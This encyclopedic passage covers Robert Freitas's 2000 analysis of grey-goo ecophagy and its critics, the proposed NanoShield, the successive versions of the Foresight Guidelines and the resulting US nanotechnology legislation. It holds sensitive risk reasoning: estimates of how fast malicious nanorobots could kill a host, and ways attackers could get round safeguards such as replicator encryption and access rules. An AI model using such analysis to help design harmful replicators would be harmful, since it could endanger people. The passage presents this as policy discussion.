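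Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, thought that Freitas had made the aerovores too fragile. Freitas assumed that ultraviolet light would disable one by breaking a single chemical bond. Yudkowsky (2000) observed that this assumption is cautious when trying to prove that nanomachines can work, but reckless when estimating how fast they could possibly replicate. He suggested allowing for 1,000 broken bonds, or 10,000. With 1,000 broken bonds, Freitas's formula gives a thinner shield, a smaller machine and about two and a half hours of warning instead of three and a half. Yudkowsky also doubted that military replicators would wait to be swept up in "neat little nets".

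### An attack in two phases

Freitas thought that the most effective malicious attack would have two phases, build and destroy, and would not try to turn the biosphere into machines. In the build phase, the attacker scatters a few replicators near the target, and they multiply as stealthily as possible. At some critical number they stop replicating and start the destroy phase, in which they only do damage.

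Freitas argued that defenders have three advantages while the attackers are replicating. The first is preparation, because governments can manufacture and position a large defending force in advance. The second is efficiency, because the attackers have to copy themselves and stay hidden at the same time, while the defenders only have to hunt. The third is leverage, because destroying a complex machine usually takes less energy, material and skill than building one. If destroying a replicator takes one second and copying it takes 100, defenders with 1 percent of the replicators' mass can keep the number of replicators steady.

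Of the defenders' advantages, only preparation remains fully effective in the destroy phase. Attackers that have stopped copying themselves can put all their effort into destruction. Leverage now helps both sides, because living tissue is also easier to destroy than to build.

Freitas calculated how quickly nanorobots could kill a person by drilling through tissue, to show why the defenders should strike early. Five trillion of them, weighing about 40 grams, would take one second. Halving their number would quadruple the time, so a one-milligram dose would take about 60 years. If a monitoring system can detect one milligram, the victim has plenty of time. Freitas described a system of 100 billion nanorobots that would circulate in the body and inspect every cell once a day.

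He then extended the idea to every plant, animal and fungus on Earth. Visiting each of their cells about once a year would take 10²¹ inspection robots, which together would occupy about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power. He calculated that they would detect a milligram of hostile machines in a 30-metre redwood within a tenth of a second.

### Whether the shield is worse than the threat

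Joy had objected to such systems before Freitas designed one. In *Wired* (2000), he wrote that Drexler's proposed shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, could develop autoimmune problems and attack the living world. He compared it with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke's prediction that the technology for a total defence would also produce weapons worse than the missiles. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he told Casey Walker that offence has the advantage because "defense has to be perfect". His later remark about an "outlandishly dangerous" shield was a response to Freitas's version.

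Freitas's reply that a ban would leave the world without countermeasures is a reason to want a shield, but it doesn't show that the shield would be safe. His designs from 2000 are a better answer to the safety concern. Satellites and soil samples cannot attack anything, and the defensive robots would ideally not copy themselves, so the harm from a malfunctioning batch would be limited by the number of robots in it.

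If someone took control of the 100 billion inspectors in one person's body, and the inspectors had the same fuel and drilling ability as Freitas's attackers, his formula implies that they would kill their host in about 40 minutes. They would not have to be built first, because the defender would already have put them in place. Joy's charge is therefore much stronger against the inspection of living cells than against Freitas's other proposals. Friend-or-foe protocols would not protect against an enemy who had stolen the codes.

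Finney objected to the timing. Robots that can enter and check every cell on Earth would be among the most advanced products of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas set them against replicators less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build the shield, Finney wrote, grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". He added that Freitas, contrary to the usual view, treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy.

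Bradbury conceded that the paper assumed roughly equal technology on both sides and perhaps did not discuss this enough. He answered that the shield could grow in stages, starting with existing instruments that monitor heat and atmospheric gases. Destruction takes few resources, and he suggested stockpiling radiation beams as weapons. If governments had prepared, he expected deployment to take "days to weeks", so the difference between 7 and 20 months would hardly matter. That may be fast enough for a slow outbreak on land, but it would be far too slow against aerovores.

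Equal technology is also a strong assumption, because the attacker chooses when to strike. A government could have machines as good as the attacker's and still lack the million stocked sites that Freitas's airborne defence requires. Somebody would have to pay for and maintain those sites before anyone had seen an aerovore.

Yudkowsky thought the contest would come too late to be the main problem. He expected the first military uses of molecular nanotechnology to be things like diamond-hard jet fighters, followed by enormous numbers of nuclear weapons. Humanity would have to survive those before anyone could "dust the biosphere". He argued that even if every calculation in the paper was correct, it did not follow that there was a safe path to nanotechnology. This does not challenge the heat calculations, but it is a serious objection to centring defence policy on ecophagy, because Freitas's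 satellites would do nothing about an ordinary war fought with better weapons.

### NanoShield

In 2006, Freitas and Michael Vassar wrote the NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival. The ideas associated with it included orbiting lasers and curtains of "utility fog", or swarms of tiny linked robots. The foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) quotes a spokesman as saying that the foundation would not pay for those in the near future. The fund was meant to pay for a theoretical study by Freitas, which he had budgeted at $30,000. The foundation's website still lists NanoShield among its current programmes.

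The study would examine whether diamond-building replicators could work outdoors. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas reported calculations showing that the key reactions would be extremely reliable at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, competing reactions might put atoms in the wrong places. A nanofactory could refrigerate the small spaces where these reactions occur, but a microscopic replicator has no room for backup production lines or for checking every step. Enough uncorrectable errors would stop it from finishing a copy.

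If Freitas is right about this, physical limits would greatly reduce what defenders have to do, while barely hindering the rest of molecular manufacturing. The silicon experiments of 2026 do not settle the question, because they ran nowhere near room temperature. Freitas's suspicion also concerns the chemistry of diamond, so replicators built from other materials might still copy themselves at room temperature, as bacteria do.

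## How the Foresight Guidelines compare

The Foresight Guidelines came from a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999, where twelve people met to draft safety rules for the same technology that Freitas's paper addressed fourteen months later. The organisers were the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that began in 1986 in response to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation that had sponsored Freitas's *Nanomedicine*. Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds took part, but Freitas is not on the list of participants.

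The group discussed drafts throughout 1999, and Merkle attached one to his testimony to Congress that June. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, presented the rules at Stanford University in January 2000. His talk, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, listed artificial fuels, sealed laboratories for hazardous experiments, and machines that need an outside signal to copy themselves. So the main safeguards were in the draft before Freitas's paper appeared in April.

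The participants were still debating whether to publish when Joy's *Wired* article came out. Freitas then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. Joy commented on version 3.6 at a workshop session in May. Version 3.7, dated 4 June, became the first public version on 14 June 2000. Freitas and Merkle later said they had helped draft the guidelines. The published history gives no details of Freitas's criticisms, so his influence on particular rules is unknown. The guidelines and the ecophagy paper responded to the same fear and came from people who knew one another's work, but the guidelines did not grow out of the paper.

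### The rules of version 3.7

One rule in the version of the guidelines that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 comes close to Freitas's moratorium. Under it, artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". A machine built to this rule would stop copying itself if it escaped, so the leak would grow little. The rule is broader than Freitas's wording because it applies wherever the machine's instructions come from, so it forbids the radio-controlled plant-eater that his moratorium seemed to allow. But an attacker wants a machine with the forbidden ability, so the rule does little against him beyond helping honest colleagues know what to look for.

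The Guidelines are more lenient on evolution than Freitas is. Version 3.7 only "discouraged" evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system, and it discouraged mutation only "outside of sealed laboratory conditions". A researcher could apparently run selection experiments on replicating hardware as long as the laboratory was sealed. Freitas had named such experiments as a way for a forager to emerge without anyone designing it. The researcher would clearly break the Guidelines only when selection had produced a machine that could survive outdoors, and might not notice that this had happened.

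Encryption is meant to keep replicators from evolving. When a living cell miscopies one letter of its DNA, the rest usually remains readable, so small changes can accumulate and selection can act on them. Version 3.7 recommends that designers encrypt a replicator's onboard plans so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". A machine that inherited a faulty copy would decode it into nonsense and build nothing. This requires a cipher that spreads a single error through the whole message. Some ciphers encode each bit separately, so one wrong bit in the copy produces only one wrong bit in the decoded plans.

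Encryption would also make it harder for a thief to reprogram a stolen replicator, but a machine that reads its own plans has to carry the key, which a skilled thief might extract. Somebody building a weapon from scratch might adopt the rule willingly, since it would keep the weapon from mutating.

Version 3.7 recommends the vitamin and broadcast architectures and adds two simpler safeguards. Designers should route control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that breaks off cannot work alone, and program in a termination date. A termination date is weak protection against a fast replicator. At Freitas's 100 seconds per copy, 110 doublings would take about three hours if nothing slowed them, so a machine set to stop after a day would stop too late. Reynolds suggested limiting the number of generations, which works at any copying speed. If copying stopped after 20 generations,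 one machine would have about a million descendants, which at Freitas's minimum size would together weigh roughly a billionth of a gram.

The Guidelines also recommend audit trails, which are records of what a replicating system has copied. After an escape, investigators could use them to find the source and estimate how many machines were loose. An attacker with his own design would omit the record-keeping, but one who had obtained a compliant design might leave a trail back to the supplier.

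Only the rules on access are meant to keep the technology away from hostile builders. Under these rules, developers should restrict the capability to develop molecular manufacturing, "whenever possible", to responsible actors who have agreed to use the Guidelines. Finished products that satisfy the Guidelines need no such restriction. Those who reject the Guidelines should, if possible, be at a disadvantage in gaining access to intellectual property, technology and markets. These rules would make it harder for a hobbyist or a small group to start, but a determined group could falsely agree to follow the Guidelines.

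Reynolds compared such limits with controls on explosives, which criminals evade by mixing fuel oil with fertiliser or through theft, bribery and blackmail. He concluded that the protection would be incomplete. This protection also depends on the code's supporters staying ahead in the technology, because a government with its own nanofactories would lose little if they shut it out.

### Where the two proposals differ

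| | Freitas (2000) | Guidelines, version 3.7 (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replicators | Immediate international moratorium on hardware experiments with autonomous foraging replicators | Voluntary design rule against replication in natural, uncontrolled environments; no treaty initiative endorsed |
| Detection | Continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, with direct sampling later | Audit trails and traceable designs; no global surveillance |
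| Defence | Long-term research programme on countermeasures | Controls should not restrict defensive work; no programme to develop defences |

The workshop participants thought there were reasonable arguments for and against a treaty, but as a group they endorsed no specific initiative. Like Reynolds, they feared that a nearly perfect ban would put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage. This argument is much weaker against Freitas's narrow moratorium than against a general ban. The Guidelines already asked developers to give up foraging replicators, so the participants had accepted most of the sacrifice his proposal required without gaining an international commitment in return.

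The voluntary Guidelines and Freitas's proposed binding prohibition differed partly in timing. Version 3.7 said the Guidelines would eventually be specific enough to support a "legally enforceable framework". It mentioned laboratory certification, random inspections, insurance requirements and stiff penalties as possible means. Freitas wanted the prohibition in place before the technology it covered existed.

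The workshop participants also hoped that the Guidelines' self-imposed controls would head off "reflexive, or poorly informed" ones, a purpose that Freitas's paper did not have. Reynolds, a law professor who had been at the workshop, called the document an inoculation against a sudden burst of legislation. He cited a 2003 study for Greenpeace, which described a moratorium on nanotechnology as impractical and probably damaging but warned that governments might impose one anyway if the industry failed to regulate itself. A code with this purpose has to be acceptable to industry, which limits how strict it can be.

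Freitas took the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA as a reason to leave biology out of his moratorium, while the workshop participants took them as evidence that self-regulation works, since privately funded researchers had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. Reynolds explained that professional norms can succeed where laws fail because colleagues notice misconduct that an official would miss, may feel bound by norms even where no law applies, and pass the norms on to the people they work with. He did not think norms were sufficient by themselves. They are least useful against deliberate harm, the danger Freitas considered most likely, because someone who sets out to cause harm has already rejected them.

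### From design rules to "immune systems"

Jacobstein rewrote the code as three scorecards for version 4, which the Foresight Institute released in 2004. Professionals, industry and governments each had their own scorecard, on which they rated their compliance with every item from 0 to 5. He took the idea from quality-control programmes in industry. Self-scoring made the rules easier to apply, but adding up the scores hides the worst failures. The scorecard for professionals has eight items and a maximum of 40, so a laboratory that used self-replicating machines in its manufacturing designs could score zero on the item against them and still get 35.

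The new rules were stricter about replicators. Following Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, version 4 called for manufacturing systems without any self-replicating machines and allowed other uses only in "approved and controlled circumstances". Any replicators people built had to be "incapable of evolutionary change", whereas version 3.7 had only discouraged evolution.

Version 4 of the Guidelines defined a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself, and classed everything else as non-self-replicating. By this definition, a broadcast-controlled replicator isn't a self-replicating machine, because its instructions come from outside. Yet the industry scorecard listed dependence on outside information as one way to make self-replicating machines safe.

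The final item on the government scorecard was that regulators should sponsor research on "advanced nanodevice defensive or immune systems". Freitas had recommended such research four years earlier. The passage on treaties also changed after Reynolds contributed an analysis by his law students. According to the revised passage, existing arms-control agreements would probably not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Adding the whole technology to those agreements would be wrong, because it is a manufacturing method and not a weapon, but adding particular military applications might be appropriate.

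Version 6 appeared in April 2006, after Freitas had reviewed the draft of version 5 in detail. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) kept the 2004 definition but applied it to the "autonomous replicator", which removed the contradiction. This definition is still broader than the class Freitas wanted to ban, since a machine can carry its own plans and equipment without being able to forage. Jacobstein wrote that manufacturing needed no autonomous replicators and that responsible organisations could make non-autonomous ones "arbitrarily safe". The remaining danger, in his view, was that terrorists might, "with considerable difficulty", turn such systems into replicators that could spread outdoors.

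Jacobstein also cited the 137 design properties in Freitas and Merkle's book, treating each as a possible point of control. He noted that Freitas and Merkle supported an earlier version of the Guidelines, and repeated their advice against replicators that can evolve or that feed on living things. Freitas and Merkle had gone further by calling for a legal prohibition. Jacobstein wanted the "least-restrictive necessary legal environment", and he still reported no agreement on a treaty.

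In 2006, Jacobstein also made a stronger claim for voluntary rules than the Guidelines had in 2004. The Guidelines had said that "soft law", meaning professional norms and codes, might in some instances work as well as "hard law". Jacobstein wrote that it was "at least as effective" in preventing unsafe practices. His main precedent was still the NIH guidelines, which concerned researchers who wanted to cooperate. He conceded that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, which is a reason to doubt his claim.

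To counter such an adversary, Jacobstein proposed active monitoring and an "immune system" that could detect and deactivate hostile machines. This brought the Guidelines close to Freitas's second and third recommendations, though Jacobstein did not propose Freitas's satellite network. Freitas wanted defensive robots that ideally would not copy themselves, but Jacobstein was less cautious on this point and thought defenders might need non-autonomous replicators to respond quickly to an attack. He accepted Joy's point that an enemy could turn an immune system against what it protects, and relied on overlapping safeguards and rapid improvement to reduce that risk.

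Version 6 seems to be the last. Foresight's later work on standards was much more modest. In *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, David Forrest, who had reviewed version 5, described helping the International Organization for Standardization define terms. After three years, the organisation still had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

### Reception

Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines. Its president, James Von Ehr, went further than the code. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the press release announcing version 3.7, he said that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge of adherence before funding advanced work. This would have given the voluntary code some force, because a laboratory that refused the pledge would have lost public money. But Freitas and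 Merkle both worked for Zyvex, so its support shows little about how other companies saw the Guidelines.

Joy had called for relinquishing the technology, but he also made suggestions that Jacobstein considered constructive. One was to require developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. Version 3.7 weakened this to possible insurance discounts for organisations that certified their compliance, and kept an insurance requirement as a future option. Insurance could reward good practice and pay for limited accidents, but it could not compensate anyone for the loss of the biosphere, and attackers would not buy it.

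Freeman Dyson thought the code might be "a bit too cautious", but added that its supporters could relax it with experience, as biologists had relaxed the recombinant DNA rules. He was most interested in encryption as protection against hijacking, and wondered whether cells had evolved something similar to stop viruses from taking over their machinery. Freitas and Merkle observed that the Guidelines looked considerably more restrictive than the bioethics principles that leading engineered biology companies subscribed to.

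The drafters had hoped that research funders would adopt the code. By 2006 Jacobstein had admitted that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult", but he believed the Guidelines had succeeded in starting a discussion. It is impossible to judge whether they would have changed anyone's conduct, because no laboratory was close to building the machines covered by the strictest rules.

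### The Guidelines in Congress

The Guidelines had their clearest effect on the wording of an American bill, H.R. 766. On 9 April 2003, Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a Zyvex board member, testified at a House Committee on Science hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. According to Freitas and Merkle, both later advised on amendments, and the Guidelines helped to shape the wording of one. The committee's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records that members added two studies on 1 May. Brad Sherman proposed one on safe nanotechnology, and David Wu proposed one on whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible.

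The committee's version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* supports Freitas and Merkle's account. Its safety study was to consider whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, and defensive technologies. The bill also listed "distribution of molecular manufacturing development", which closely follows the Guidelines' rule on access. The House passed the bill, H.R. 766, on 7 May by 405 votes to 19.

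The debate in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) was largely about economic growth and research funding, so the large majority does not show that Congress was worried about replicators. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that some of the concerns seemed to belong to science fiction and pointed to the health effects of tiny particles as a real issue. Sherman, who had proposed the safety study, spoke about creating new levels of intelligence.

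The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became law on 3 December 2003, called for a study of responsible development that covered self-replicating machines, their release, encryption and defensive technologies. Of the safety topics in the House bill, the Act dropped only the distribution of molecular manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle wrote that the law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures without a machine to place them. They overlooked the next paragraph of the law, which called for the separate study of responsible development.

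Congress narrowed the feasibility study much more. The House had asked for the main technical barriers to molecular manufacturing, an estimate of when it might become commercially possible, and a research agenda if it proved feasible. The final Act required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. In comments that Rawstern (2003) published on the website Nanotechnology Now, Chris Phoenix complained that the Act "deliberately excludes study of molecular nanotechnology". That was true of the feasibility study, but Congress still wanted the safety study to give advice on controlling the replicators that Freitas feared.

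The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, carried out both studies as part of a wider review of federal nanotechnology research. Jacobstein discussed the Guidelines at a workshop on feasibility in February 2005, and a second workshop in March dealt with responsible development. The results were due in June 2005, but the report, *A Matter of Size*, came out in 2006. Its committee read the question about self-assembly broadly enough to consider Drexler's proposed manufacturing systems. It found that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could yet reliably predict their error rates, speed or efficiency. The committee favoured funding researchers who could link their models to experimental demonstrations.
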